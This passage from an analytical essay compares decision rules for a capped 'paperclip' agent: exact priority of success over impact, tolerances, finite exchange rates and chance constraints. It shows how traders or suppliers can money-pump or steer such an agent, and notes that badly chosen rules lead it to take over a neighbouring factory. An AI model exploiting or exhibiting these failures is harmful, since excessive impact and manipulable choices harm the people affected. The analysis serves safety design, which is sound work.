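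But 0.5 is also the largest penalty any impact can incur. A plan with a 0.995 chance of success scores at least 9.45, however much it disrupts, so the agent prefers it to C. The formula prevents the agent from accepting unlimited impact for a one-in-a-billion gain in its chance of success, but not for a gain of one and a half percentage points. It also gives the agent too little reason to avoid small risks of large impacts. A 1 per cent chance of unlimited impact incurs a penalty of only 0.005, which is less than the penalty for a certain impact of 0.2. If the agent keeps a running total of its impact, it will have almost no reason to avoid further damage once the total is high.

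A finite exchange rate between success and impact behaves differently. The table shows how three agents that hold plan C respond to other plans.

| Plan on offer | Exact version | Armstrong's formula, a = 1 | Finite rate, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 12) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (0.980000001, 1,000,000) | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| (0.995, 1,000,000) | accepts | accepts | refuses |

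Armstrong's formula limits the subordinate value, which makes sense if that value is money and the primary one is human life. In a capped agent, the subordinate value is everything the agent might disturb, which can matter far more than ten paperclips. The cap already limits the value of success, so with a finite rate the agent can gain at most M by succeeding. It will therefore never accept an expected impact above M if doing nothing would have no impact. If making the paperclips requires more disruption than that, it won't make them, and neither would Armstrong's imagined satisficer.

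The designer still has to choose M, and the exact version seemed attractive partly because it avoided that choice. Making M enormous to ensure that the agent does its job isn't safe either. When the agent can always become a little more reliable by causing more impact, as in the earlier example, raising M a hundredfold increases its impact about tenfold, and if M reaches 10^15, the agent takes over the neighbouring factory.

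## Does ignoring small differences solve the problem?

The tolerance version does stop the runaway impact that exact comparison causes. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent treats plans C and D as equally reliable and leaves the neighbouring factory alone. In the earlier examples, it doesn't recount its paperclips and makes only one spare.

But a tolerance creates new problems, which depend on what the agent measures it from. If the agent compares plans two at a time, its preferences form a cycle, and a trader can exploit this with a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. If the agent measures from the best plan on offer, there is no cycle within any single choice, but someone who controls the list of plans can steer which one the agent picks.

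### Comparing plans in pairs

In the cycle described earlier, the agent compares plans A, B and C in pairs and prefers A to B and B to C on impact, but C to A on success. Suppose the agent holds C and a trader offers it swaps that each add 1 unit of impact.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives, with all fees so far | Reason for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (0.98, 9) | B (0.94, 6) | tied on success, less impact |
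| 2 | B (0.94, 6) | A (0.90, 3) | tied on success, less impact |
| 3 | A (0.90, 3) | C (0.98, 12) | success higher by 0.08 |

The agent is back at C with 3 more units of impact, and the trader can start again. On the first two trades, the fee has to stay below 4 units, the difference in impact between the plans. The fee for the third trade has no limit, so the agent would accept a fee of a million units to get from A to C.

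An agent that knew all three offers in advance would stop after the first. The trader can still exploit it by using the order of offers that Gustafsson's dean used on the academic. The trader first asks for a payment to leave the agent with C and make no further offers. If the agent declines, the trader will offer A in exchange for C, and if the agent declines that too, B. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take B over C at the last offer, so it would take A over B at the middle offer. Refusing to pay therefore leads to A, and the agent prefers C to A at any price, so it pays, even though it could have kept C without paying by refusing every offer.

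This is a money pump in the strict sense, and nobody can run one on the exact version. The agent also can't protect itself by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Under the pairwise rule, A loses to C, C loses to B, and B loses to A, so the rule doesn't pick a plan.

### Tversky's job applicants

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of ranking a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats candidates within 3 points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. If three candidates have scores spaced 2 points apart and those with higher scores have less experience, the employer's preferences form a cycle.

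Tversky showed that people can be led into such cycles. He offered students pairs from a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. From 18 students he picked eight who had shown signs of the pattern, and six of them had cyclic preferences in the main experiment. They mostly chose the bigger prize when the odds were close and the better chance of winning when the odds were far apart. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

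He doubted that this was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives nearly the right answer, provided that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", but an agent that trades with others can't rely on that condition.

Making the tolerance gradual, so that small differences in success count for a little instead of nothing, doesn't generally prevent the cycle. Tversky proved this for agents that compare two options criterion by criterion, convert each difference into a score with a continuous increasing function for that criterion, and add up the scores. With two criteria, the preferences are transitive only if both functions are the same apart from a change of units. With three or more, they are transitive only if every function is a straight line.

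For example, suppose the agent counts a lead of g percentage points in success as worth g²/5 units of impact. A lead of 4 points is worth 3.2 units, which is less than the 4-unit difference in impact between neighbouring plans, so the agent prefers A to B and B to C. A lead of 8 points is worth 12.8 units, which is more than the 8-unit difference between A and C, so it prefers C to A. This is the same cycle as before, even though the agent no longer ignores any differences.

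### Measuring from the best plan on offer

Researchers in automated planning use a tolerance that avoids cycles within a single choice. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, considered a strict ranking of objectives too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. Their planner finds the best value on the first objective, keeps every action within a set "slack" of that value, and then applies the next objective to the actions it kept. In their driving example, it accepts up to 10 seconds of extra expected travel time to use roads where the car can drive itself.

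The paperclip agent used this rule, with a cut-off of 0.93, to choose B from A, B and C. The rule cannot produce a cycle, because the agent only has to find the plan with the lowest impact among those that pass.

However, the cut-off depends on which plans are available. If C is unavailable, the best plan is B, the cut-off falls to 0.89, and the agent takes A instead of B. C therefore affects the choice between A and B even though the agent never takes C. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing an option the agent wouldn't choose leave its choice unchanged. (This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.) An expected-utility maximizer satisfies it because its scores for A and B don't depend on the other options.

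*Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) identifies a weaker condition that the agent's choices still meet. The paper extends Tversky's rule to longer lists of criteria by discarding whatever falls too far below the best on one criterion and then applying the next. The condition requires that in any collection of menus, some option makes another irrelevant, so that removing the second from any menu containing both never changes the choice. For instance, a diner might ignore the steak tartare in any restaurant that also serves pizza, because pizza is a bad sign about the kitchen, and still not order the pizza. Plan C makes plan A irrelevant in the same way. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, for finite menus drawn from a countable set of options, a series of criteria with tolerances can produce a pattern of choices exactly when the pattern meets this condition. The agent's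 choices are therefore regular enough for a trader to learn and use.

### Steering with a plan the agent never picks

Suppose a supplier wants to sell the agent the spare roll of wire in plan B. Left to itself, the agent would follow plan A and use the wire on its workbench. So the supplier also advertises plan C, with its second machine and inspector. The agent doesn't buy C, but C raises the cut-off enough to rule out A, so the agent buys the roll. The supplier never has to deliver the second machine, because it only needs the agent to believe that it could.

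A supplier who would rather sell C can advertise a plan such as (0.995, 1,000,000). This raises the cut-off to 0.945, which rules out B as well. The agent then takes C, because the advertised plan has far more impact than C. Someone who wanted the agent to fail more often could hide C, so that the agent settles for A.

An unchosen plan can raise the cut-off to 0.95 at most, because no plan can have a chance of success above 1. If the agent has a low-impact plan that is at least 95 per cent reliable, nobody can make it ineligible by adding another plan.

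None of these agents has chosen a dominated plan, since A, B and C each have something in their favour. But an unchosen plan can also produce a sure loss. Suppose the agent holds A, and a trader tells it that it can do one of three things:

- refuse and keep A, which is (0.90, 1)
- take C, which is (0.98, 9)
- pay 1 unit of impact and then choose between A and B, which would be (0.90, 2) and (0.94, 6) after the fee

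With C on the list, the cut-off is 0.93, so only C and B (with the fee) pass. The agent prefers B and pays the fee. C is then gone, the cut-off falls to 0.89, and the agent takes A, the plan it started with, but has lost the fee.

An agent that foresaw its change of mind would know that paying leads to A, and would take C instead. But this foresight exposes it to the dean's order of offers. It rules out every result it knows it won't reach, so it compares only two results at each offer. With only two results to compare, the slack rule leads to the same choices as the pairwise rule, so the agent pays any price to keep C.

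An agent could avoid both traps by listing every plan it could follow, choosing one by the slack rule and sticking to it. Whenever the list includes a plan with a wasted fee, it also includes the same plan without the fee, which is equally likely to succeed and has less impact, so the agent never chooses a sure loss. However, the agent must sometimes stick to its plan even when reapplying the rule would lead to a different choice, as it would after paying to choose between A and B. It also has to know the offers in advance, because an unexpected one would require a new list.

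### Slack over many steps

When a plan has many steps, the designer has to decide whether the tolerance applies to each step or to the whole plan. If the agent may give up 0.05 of its chance of success at each of ten steps, it could lose 0.5 in total. Wray and colleagues prevent this by giving each step only a fraction 1 − γ of the total tolerance, where γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and a total tolerance of 0.05, each step gets 0.0005.

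In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) apply a similar tolerance to agents that learn by trial and error. They prove that an agent with a tolerance of τ at each step eventually loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on its first objective. This guarantee is useful when τ is tiny, but with τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 the limit is 5. If the first objective is a probability, that limit has no effect, because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

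Dividing the slack among the steps rules out too many actions and can give plans arbitrarily worse than the best one the total slack allows, as Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. They instead apply the slack to the whole plan, measured from the start, and show that the best plan may then have to be randomized.

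The paperclip agent has a reason to randomize too. If it follows A with probability 0.25 and B otherwise, its overall chance of success is 0.93, exactly at the cut-off, and its expected impact is 4 instead of B's 5. The agent then sometimes follows a plan that would be ineligible by itself. It also gives up the full 0.05 of reliability, although the designer may have meant the tolerance only to cover differences too small to matter.

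### Stefánsson's trilemma

A similar dispute has arisen over the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". The principle calls for measures against a possible harm even when nobody is sure it will occur. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proved that the principle is difficult to turn into a decision rule that still allows trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

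The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches replied in 2021 with a lexical utility model, which Daniel Steel and Bartha extended to several catastrophic risks in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). Like the Safety First vectors, the model puts the probability of catastrophe strictly before ordinary costs and benefits. If we treat failing to make ten paperclips as the catastrophe and impact as the ordinary cost, the model is very nearly the exact version.

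Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that any such model either gives extreme weight to the smallest possible difference, permits cycles of choices, or leads to paralysis. In his main example, a government is deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. Its experts agree that without a lockdown at most x − 1 more patients will need intensive care, and the economic gain seems to justify staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts x patients, the number that counts as a catastrophe. If there is any chance that this expert is right, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though x is only one more than the other experts' maximum.

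The government could reply that the line is vague and that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But then some economic gain would justify one more patient, a further gain would justify another, and so on until the number was clearly catastrophic. The government should then prefer the policy it started with, so its choices form a cycle. Tversky's car buyer ends up in the same position. He adds one cheap accessory after another to a $2,089 car until it costs $2,593, and then finds he would rather have the plain one.

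The government could also say that at some point in the sequence it becomes indeterminate which policy is better. If it may then choose either policy, it can still go round the cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option, even though it must choose one of them.

Stefánsson raises the same problem for probabilities. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. If their warnings raised the probability of disaster at all, the lexical model required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits. A rule that ignored negligible risks would have allowed the experiment, but one more dissenting professor might have pushed the risk just over the limit. He adds that the limits Lee-Stronach and Smith set on which risks are worth considering have the same problem, since both are precise.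 Smith's 2025 model still uses degrees of abnormality, so the objection seems to apply to it too.

### Does the trilemma hold for an agent with numerical probabilities?

An agent with numerical probabilities can avoid paralysis, because a program that compares two numbers always gets an answer. It can also avoid cycles if it doesn't apply a tolerance when comparing plans in pairs. Plans A, B and C are a short version of Stefánsson's sequence of policies, with two small steps before the difference becomes too large to ignore.

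Measuring slack from the best plan still gives extreme weight to small differences in success, but only at the cut-off, whereas the exact version gives that weight to every difference. Suppose the agent can choose between a plan with a 0.93 chance of success and 1 unit of impact, and a plan with a 0.98 chance and 1,000,000 units. The first plan just passes, so the agent takes it. If its chance of success were 0.929999, the agent would choose the second plan instead. This happens less often than under the exact version, where a tiny difference decides almost every choice, but there is still no limit on how much extra impact the agent will accept.

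The designer can defend one sharp line, the cap itself. Stefánsson grants that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may differ in kind from a near miss, and someone who needs exactly ten paperclips can likewise say that nine is different in kind from ten. No such reason supports a sharp line at a 93 per cent chance of getting ten, and there is even less reason for a line that moves when a supplier advertises another machine.

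Defenders of the lexical model have a practical reply. Bartha and DesRoches argue that in some urgent decisions the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for standard decision theory, so a simple priority may be the best available guide. Steel and Bartha say that such a priority may be a good enough approximation, and may work better in practice than a theory that needs precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts that they may well be right, and presents his trilemma as a theoretical drawback of the model.

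This reply is much weaker for the agents considered here, which already assign a probability to every plan and use it to choose. Their probabilities may be rough, like the employer's IQ scores, but roughness isn't a reason to ignore small differences. If the agent has allowed for its errors and still expects B to succeed four percentage points more often than A, those four points are worth something to it. An expected-utility maximizer with a finite rate M values them at 0.04 × M units of impact. Such an agent avoids all three of Stefánsson's problems because a smaller difference in success always has a proportionally smaller effect, but it no longer gives success priority over impact.

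## What changes if the goal is to succeed with at least a set probability?

The threshold version keeps the priority of success over impact but stops paying for certainty once it has enough. The designer picks a number d, the chance of failure they can accept, and the agent solves

minimize E[impact] subject to P(u ≥ c) ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.1, the agent needs at least a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips and otherwise considers only impact. This ends the exact version's runaway costs. But the agent now violates independence, which lets a trader run a money pump on it in the strict sense. The designer can block the pump by applying the constraint once, to everything the agent will ever do, but that has other drawbacks.

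### From heating oil to paperclips

Charnes and Cooper named this kind of problem in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). The method grew out of work on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which they and Gifford Symonds had described a year earlier in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Demand for heating oil depends on the weather and storage is limited, so no plan can guarantee enough oil for every conceivable winter. If the planner only has to meet demand with 95 per cent probability, many plans may be acceptable, and the planner can choose the cheapest.

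The paperclip agent's problem has the same form, with impact in place of cost. A 90 per cent threshold prevents most of the excessive behaviour seen in the exact version. In the earlier examples, the agent no longer has a reason to take over the neighbouring factory, recount its paperclips or make spares, because it already meets the threshold without doing so.

The threshold also gives the agent a best plan where the exact version had none. In the earlier example where more impact always helped a little, an agent with a 99 per cent threshold stops at an impact of 9, and one with a 99.9 per cent threshold stops at 99. Each extra nine in the threshold multiplies the impact by about ten, so a designer who sets the threshold too high will still get a disruptive agent.

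### A reversal that a trader can use

To see what the cure costs, take three new plans, again written as a probability of success and an expected impact:

- X = (0.95, 10)
- Y = (0.85, 1)
- Z = (1, 0)

The agent prefers X to Y because Y falls short of 90 per cent. Suppose a colleague will toss a fair coin. On heads, the colleague will hand over ten finished paperclips (Z). On tails, the agent has to make them itself. Before the toss, planning to use X on tails gives a 97.5 per cent chance of success and an expected impact of 5, while planning to use Y gives a 92.5 per cent chance and an expected impact of 0.5. Both plans pass the 90 per cent threshold, so the agent now prefers Y for its lower impact.

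As in an earlier example, mixing in a good outcome has reversed the agent's preference, which violates independence. The agent can't fail on heads, so the whole 10 per cent allowance is left for tails. Because tails comes up half the time, the agent can accept a 20 per cent chance of failure there, and Y has only a 15 per cent chance. Once the coin has landed tails, the rule again allows only a 10 per cent chance of failure, so Y is no longer acceptable.

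A short-sighted agent, which treats each choice as if it were its last, can be made to waste impact whichever way the coin lands. Suppose it starts out planning to use X on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace X with Y, in a trade that adds 2 units of impact. The agent accepts, because (0.925, 2.5) meets the required probability with less impact than (0.975, 5). If the coin lands tails, the trader offers X back for another 2 units. The agent accepts again, and would have accepted however much impact the trade added, because Y alone falls short of the required probability. It ends up with X, as it first planned, but has wasted 4 units of impact, or 2 if the coin lands heads and the second trade never happens.

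Making a plan at the start doesn't help if the agent reconsiders it later. The agent pays for the swap because it intends to keep Y, then gives Y up when the coin lands tails.

An agent that predicts its own later choice would refuse the swap. The trader can exploit this agent with the set-up that Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump. This time the agent starts out with Y on tails, and the trader says that if the coin lands tails, it will offer X in exchange. The agent knows it would accept, so doing nothing now leads to (0.975, 5). The trader also offers to lock in Y before the toss for 2 units of impact. The agent pays, because (0.925, 2.5) is better by its own rule. But it could have had (0.925, 0.5) by refusing both offers. (For the same reason, it might pay not to learn how the coin landed.)

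| How the agent chooses | Plan for tails at the start | What it does | Result | Result of refusing every offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | X | pays 2 for Y, then 2 for X if the coin lands tails | (0.975, 8) | (0.975, 5) |
| Predicts its later choice | Y | pays 2 to lock in Y | (0.925, 2.5) | (0.925, 0.5) |
| Keeps to its plan | Y | refuses both offers | (0.925, 0.5) | (0.925, 0.5) |

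In each of the first two rows, the agent is worse off however the coin lands. No trader could do this to the exact version. Gustafsson's argument here needs fewer premises than his argument for continuity, since it assumes neither completeness nor transitivity.

### Can the agent simply keep to its plan?

The last agent in the table follows what philosophers call resolute choice. It carries out the plan it adopted, even where it would choose differently without one. It loses nothing in the short-sighted agent's position either. There it pays 2 units to replace X with Y and then keeps Y. The result, (0.925, 2.5), is better by its rule than the (0.975, 5) it started with.

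Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might manage this, and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. Suppose an agent has planned to keep Y and then sees the coin land tails. If it still prefers X, keeping Y means choosing against its current preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier has defended such choices on the ground that the agent does better by following its plan than it would have done without one. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies once the coin has landed, because the agent's alternative is now X, which it prefers.

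Perhaps the agent comes to prefer Y when it adopts the plan. Gustafsson regards this as a concession, because preferences that an agent has to abandon to avoid a loss still seem irrational. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to choose X, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. But binding itself in this way is an extra option, which the trader's set-up didn't include and which might have a price. Finally, the agent might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson sees no reason why it should once its reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed.

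These are objections to a theory of rational preference, and a designer can accept most of them without worrying. If the agent works out its whole policy before it starts and never reconsiders, the designer has already committed it to that policy, so it has no reason to pay a trader for a way to commit itself. Gustafsson could say that this agent no longer faces the original decision problem, but keeping the agent out of that problem was the designer's aim.

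A more direct reply is also possible. Gustafsson assumes that what an agent should do after tails doesn't depend on what would have happened after heads, but a designer who runs a thousand copies of the agent, each with its own coin, can reasonably reject this. About 500 copies get heads, and all of them succeed. If the other 500 use Y, about 425 of them succeed. The total is then about 925, more than the 900 the designer asked for, and the total impact is 500. If they use X, about 975 copies succeed in all, but the total impact is 5,000. Heads actually happened to about half the copies, so it makes sense for the designer to take it into account.

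The reply is weaker for a single agent that does a single job. Its designer has to decide whether "a 90 per cent chance" means the chance at the start or the chance at every point along the way. Keeping Y after tails is right only if it means the chance at the start.

### Why the agent would rather toss a coin

Without the colleague's offer, the agent can do better than either X or Y by tossing its own coin to choose between them. An even toss gives (0.90, 5.5), which just passes and has 4.5 units less impact than X. An expected-utility maximizer would never strictly prefer the toss to both plans.

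Such tosses can stay simple. According to *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016), a controller with K constraints never needs to choose at random among more than K + 1 sequences of actions, or two if there is one constraint. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for agents that choose again in every state. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a best policy that picks between two actions in each state by tossing a weighted coin. If the constraint allows no failure, the agent doesn't need the coin. In their tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, adding the coin improved existing algorithms without loosening the safety limits.

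If the paperclip agent's coin selects Y, the agent's plan falls short of the required probability, and another toss would restore a 90 per cent chance of success. If the coin selects X, another toss would cut the agent's expected impact by 4.5 units. An agent that reapplies its rule after every toss therefore keeps tossing and never starts work. A trader who owned the only coin could make the agent accept almost 4.5 units of extra impact for another toss after each X, and any amount after each Y.

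Some preferences for tossing a coin are sensible. Gustafsson discusses the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, but once the coin has landed she doesn't want to toss it again. Gustafsson's explanation is that she cares about fairness, so a child getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from that child getting it by favouritism. The paperclip agent has no such reason to stop, because a coin toss doesn't make paperclips any better. It can toss once and accept the result only if it keeps to its plan.

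*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that it is hard to get people to accept randomization in many applications because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. If the agent used Y and failed, its engineer would have to explain that a coin flip chose the less reliable method. If the designer forbids randomization, the agent has to use X, which raises its expected impact from 5.5 to 10.

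Forbidding randomization can also make planning much harder. When randomization is allowed, a computer can treat a constrained decision process as a linear program, a standard type of problem that has fast solution methods. Without it, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The post proves this by taking a well-known problem, whether a route can visit every point of a network exactly once and return to its start, and rewriting it as a constrained decision process.

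### A price that changes from problem to problem

The choice between X and Y implies an exchange rate between success and impact. X costs 9 more units of impact and succeeds more often by 0.10, so the rate is

(10 − 1) / (0.95 − 0.85) = 90 units of impact per unit of probability

or 0.9 units per percentage point. In constrained optimization this number is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it measures how much more impact the agent would have to accept if the designer raised the threshold slightly.

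Replacing the constraint with this number does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy it. If the agent maximizes 90 × (probability of success) − (expected impact), then X, Y and the coin toss all score 75.5, so it may take Y, which breaks the constraint. With a slightly higher rate it always takes X, and with a slightly lower one it always takes Y, so no rate makes the toss the only best choice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal mixture gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

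No single rate produces both of the agent's preferences about the trader's coin, just as no single rate fitted its earlier reversal between plans A and C.

The rate also depends on which plans are available. If X had an impact of 100, the rate would be (100 − 1) / 0.10 = 990. If a plan (0.90, 1) were available, the agent would take it and accept no additional impact for further reliability. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the difference between constraints and fixed penalties with a path-planning problem in which the short route crosses an unsafe region. With a fixed penalty for risk, the path cuts through part of the region, and with a strict priority for safety, it goes around. A constraint can produce either path, depending on where the designer sets the limit.

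A changing rate wastes impact when the agent has several tasks. Suppose it has one task with plans X and Y, and a second with plans (0.95, 100) and (0.85, 1). If the 90 per cent threshold applies to each task, the agent tosses a coin in both. Its expected impact is 5.5 in the first and 50.5 in the second, or 56 in total, and it expects to complete 1.8 tasks. It could instead take the reliable plan in the first task and the unreliable one in the second. It would still expect to complete 1.8 tasks, with a total impact of only 11. The pair of choices it actually makes is therefore dominated on expected successes and expected impact, though neither choice is dominated within its own task. (The chance that both tasks succeed is slightly higher with the coins, at 0.81 instead of 0.8075.)

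Operations researchers have argued over similar problems. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with models that put a cost on whatever the planner has to do after a shortfall. They distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence between the two, and concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The published *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* argued that the simple example behind this conclusion was wrong. Whoever was right about that example, the distinction matters for the two paperclip tasks. The constraint is equivalent to a price of 90 on the first task and 990 on the second, although the designer has no reason to value success on the second eleven times as highly.

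### Ten tasks at 92 per cent

A threshold for each task has another defect, which appears even when the tasks are identical. Suppose the agent has ten independent tasks and follows a plan with a 0.92 chance of success in each. Every plan passes. The probability that all ten succeed is

0.92^10 ≈ 0.43

For a hundred tasks, it is about 0.0002.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer needs. If the tasks are errands for ten different people, 9.2 successes on average may be acceptable. But if each task is to make one of the ten paperclips, a single failure ruins the job. The agent will complete that job at least 90 per cent of the time if the designer describes it as one task, but may complete it only 43 per cent of the time if the designer describes it as ten.

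Huemer's courts and artists raised this problem for moral thresholds, and Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves how general it is. He considers rules that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it to the alternatives. He then asks four things of such a rule:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It permits some acts that carry a risk of violating a moral constraint.
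- It forbids some acts that aren't certain to violate one.
- It treats morally equivalent acts alike.

No rule of this kind can do all four. Any rule that does the first three needs some fixed limit on risk, and enough permitted risks will add up to a forbidden one. Replacing the probability with an average or a variance doesn't help.

Lee-Stronach mentions that a defender of thresholds could insist that only one level of description counts, which would settle whether to judge acts separately or together. The defender could also let the limit vary with the situation. Lee-Stronach warns that either move may be ad hoc, and his own solutions give up the fixed limit. One of them ranks the two values lexicographically, which for a paperclip agent means going back to the exact version.

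The designer can also tighten the threshold for each task. For ten independent tasks to succeed together with a probability of 0.90, each needs a probability of about 0.9895. If they aren't independent, 0.99 each is enough, because the ten chances of failure add up to at most 0.10. But dividing the allowed chance of failure equally doesn't account for reliability that may be harder to achieve in one task than in another.

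### One constraint on the whole policy

A designer can avoid all these problems by applying the constraint to the agent's entire policy, evaluated when the agent is switched on. This fixes the level of description, and the choice isn't ad hoc, because a machine has a definite start and a designer who wants something from the whole run. The agent then divides its allowance among tasks to minimize total impact, so it doesn't accept an impact of 990 for reliability on one task when it could get the same gain on another with an impact of 90. If it also carries out its policy without recalculating, it keeps Y after tails and acts on the result of its own coin flip, so none of the trades above can exploit it.

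The agent first has to find such a policy. Constrained decision processes, unlike lexicographic ones, may have no policy that is best from every starting point, so the agent can't work out the best action in each state separately. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. Its algorithm replaces the overall constraint with a stricter one that applies to each possible history separately, and any policy that meets the stricter constraint also meets the original. The algorithm solved a problem with more than 10^13 states in three minutes, and its solutions were typically a few per cent worse than the best.

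Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make the overall probability easier to calculate by including the agent's remaining safety budget in its state. For example, suppose the agent has wire for eleven paperclips, needs ten sound ones, and spoils one in a hundred. Its budget is one spoiled paperclip. Write q(b, k) for the probability of exceeding a budget of b with k paperclips still to make. Then

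q(b, k) = 0.01 × q(b − 1, k − 1) + 0.99 × q(b, k − 1)

where q is 1 once the budget is negative and 0 if the wire runs out before that. At the start, q(1, 11) is about 0.005. If the first paperclip is faulty, the probability of failure jumps to q(0, 10), or about 0.096. Lu and Yi use a recursion of this kind to certify policies when the agent has to learn the probabilities from data. They show that chance constraints needn't make the learning require much more data, but they assume that some solver can find the best certified policy, and don't claim that it would be fast.

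The results may also surprise the designer. Suppose the wire is bad one day in ten. With good wire the agent always succeeds at an impact of 1, and with bad wire it can succeed only at an impact of 9. If the constraint requires a 90 per cent chance of success, the policy with the least impact is to make paperclips on good days and do nothing on bad ones. Anyone who needs paperclips on a bad day will never get them. Similarly, suppose the constraint requires a 90 per cent chance that all ten tasks succeed. Once one task fails, finishing the others can't help meet the constraint, so the agent will abandon them to reduce its impact. This makes sense for ten paperclips that are useless as an incomplete set, but not for errands for ten people.

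Fixing the constraint at the start also requires the designer to know what the agent will be asked to do. If an unexpected task arrives, it has to share the old allowance, which may already be used up, or get a new one. Giving every task a new allowance brings back the problem of the ten tasks. An agent that is restarted and recalculates from its present position also gets the full 10 per cent again.

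If the agent has no fixed end date, a single allowance for failure may be impossible. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure each day has less than a 90 per cent chance of getting through 106 days without failing. Shen and colleagues make the same point about systems with unbounded uncertainty, for which no policy can guarantee a fixed level of safety forever. Their constraint instead covers a limited number of steps ahead and applies again in every safe state the agent reaches.

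A paperclip agent under a rule like this would have to meet the 90 per cent threshold both before the toss and after tails. It would therefore refuse both of the trader's opening offers, since each would leave it with Y, and it could no longer neglect the days with bad wire. But it would have to use X whenever the coin landed tails, so its expected impact before the toss would be 5, compared with 0.5 for the agent that keeps to its original plan.

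## What happens at the threshold, and who can move the agent's estimate of success?

At the threshold, a tiny change in the agent's estimate of success can cause a large change in what it does. Suppose its estimate for a plan with an impact of 1 falls from 0.900 to 0.899. The threshold version must then abandon that plan, even if the only other plan that passes has an impact of 20. Anyone who can shift the estimate slightly, such as a supplier, a rival or the agent itself, can cause or prevent a large action.

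Because of the jump, the agent may also accept extra impact to avoid learning something that would help it succeed, and it may prefer a less accurate test to a more accurate one.

### A difference of one in a thousand

Suppose the agent has two plans for making ten paperclips, and its wire may be good or bad:

- The cheap plan has an impact of 1. It always succeeds with good wire, but with bad wire it succeeds with probability 0.2.
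- The heavy plan has an impact of 20 and succeeds with probability 0.95 whichever wire the agent has.

If the wire is good with probability g, the low-impact plan succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8g. It meets a 90 per cent threshold as long as g is at least 0.875.

At exactly 0.875, almost any bad news makes the agent switch. A report that is 1.2 per cent more likely with bad wire than with good lowers the estimate to 0.899. If the agent's estimate comes from 1,000 test runs with 900 successes, someone who falsifies a single result can add 19 units of impact. Chance variation in the test results can have the same effect, because the agent would need about 360,000 runs to distinguish 0.899 from 0.900 with reasonable confidence.

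An agent with a smooth trade-off, which maximizes M × (probability of success) − (expected impact), also switches plans at some point. With M = 380, it switches at the same point as the threshold agent, 0.90. At that point it considers the two plans equally good, because the heavy plan's extra five percentage points of reliability offset its 19 extra units of impact. If a false report shifts one estimate by 0.001, this agent loses at most 380 × 0.001 = 0.38 units from the resulting mistake. The threshold agent loses 19 units by its own criterion, because the low-impact plan really did pass the threshold.

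The smooth agent also needs stronger evidence before it takes a more disruptive action. The table starts from g = 0.9, where the less disruptive plan has a 0.92 chance of success. It shows how many times more likely a report must be if the wire is bad than if it is good before the agent switches to the more disruptive plan.

| Impact of the heavy plan | Threshold version | Finite rate, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
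| 20 | about 1.3 | about 3.9 |
| 60 | about 1.3 | 36 |
| 80 | about 1.3 | no report is enough |

The threshold version needs no more evidence for an impact of 80, or of a million, than for an impact of 20.

A manipulator doesn't have to lie. Suppose a supplier who profits from the heavy plan installs an alarm that always rings when the wire is bad and rings slightly less than seven times in nine when it is good. The agent knows all this and revises its beliefs correctly. After a ring, g is just under 0.875, so the agent uses the heavy plan. The alarm rings almost 80 per cent of the time, although the wire is bad only 10 per cent of the time.

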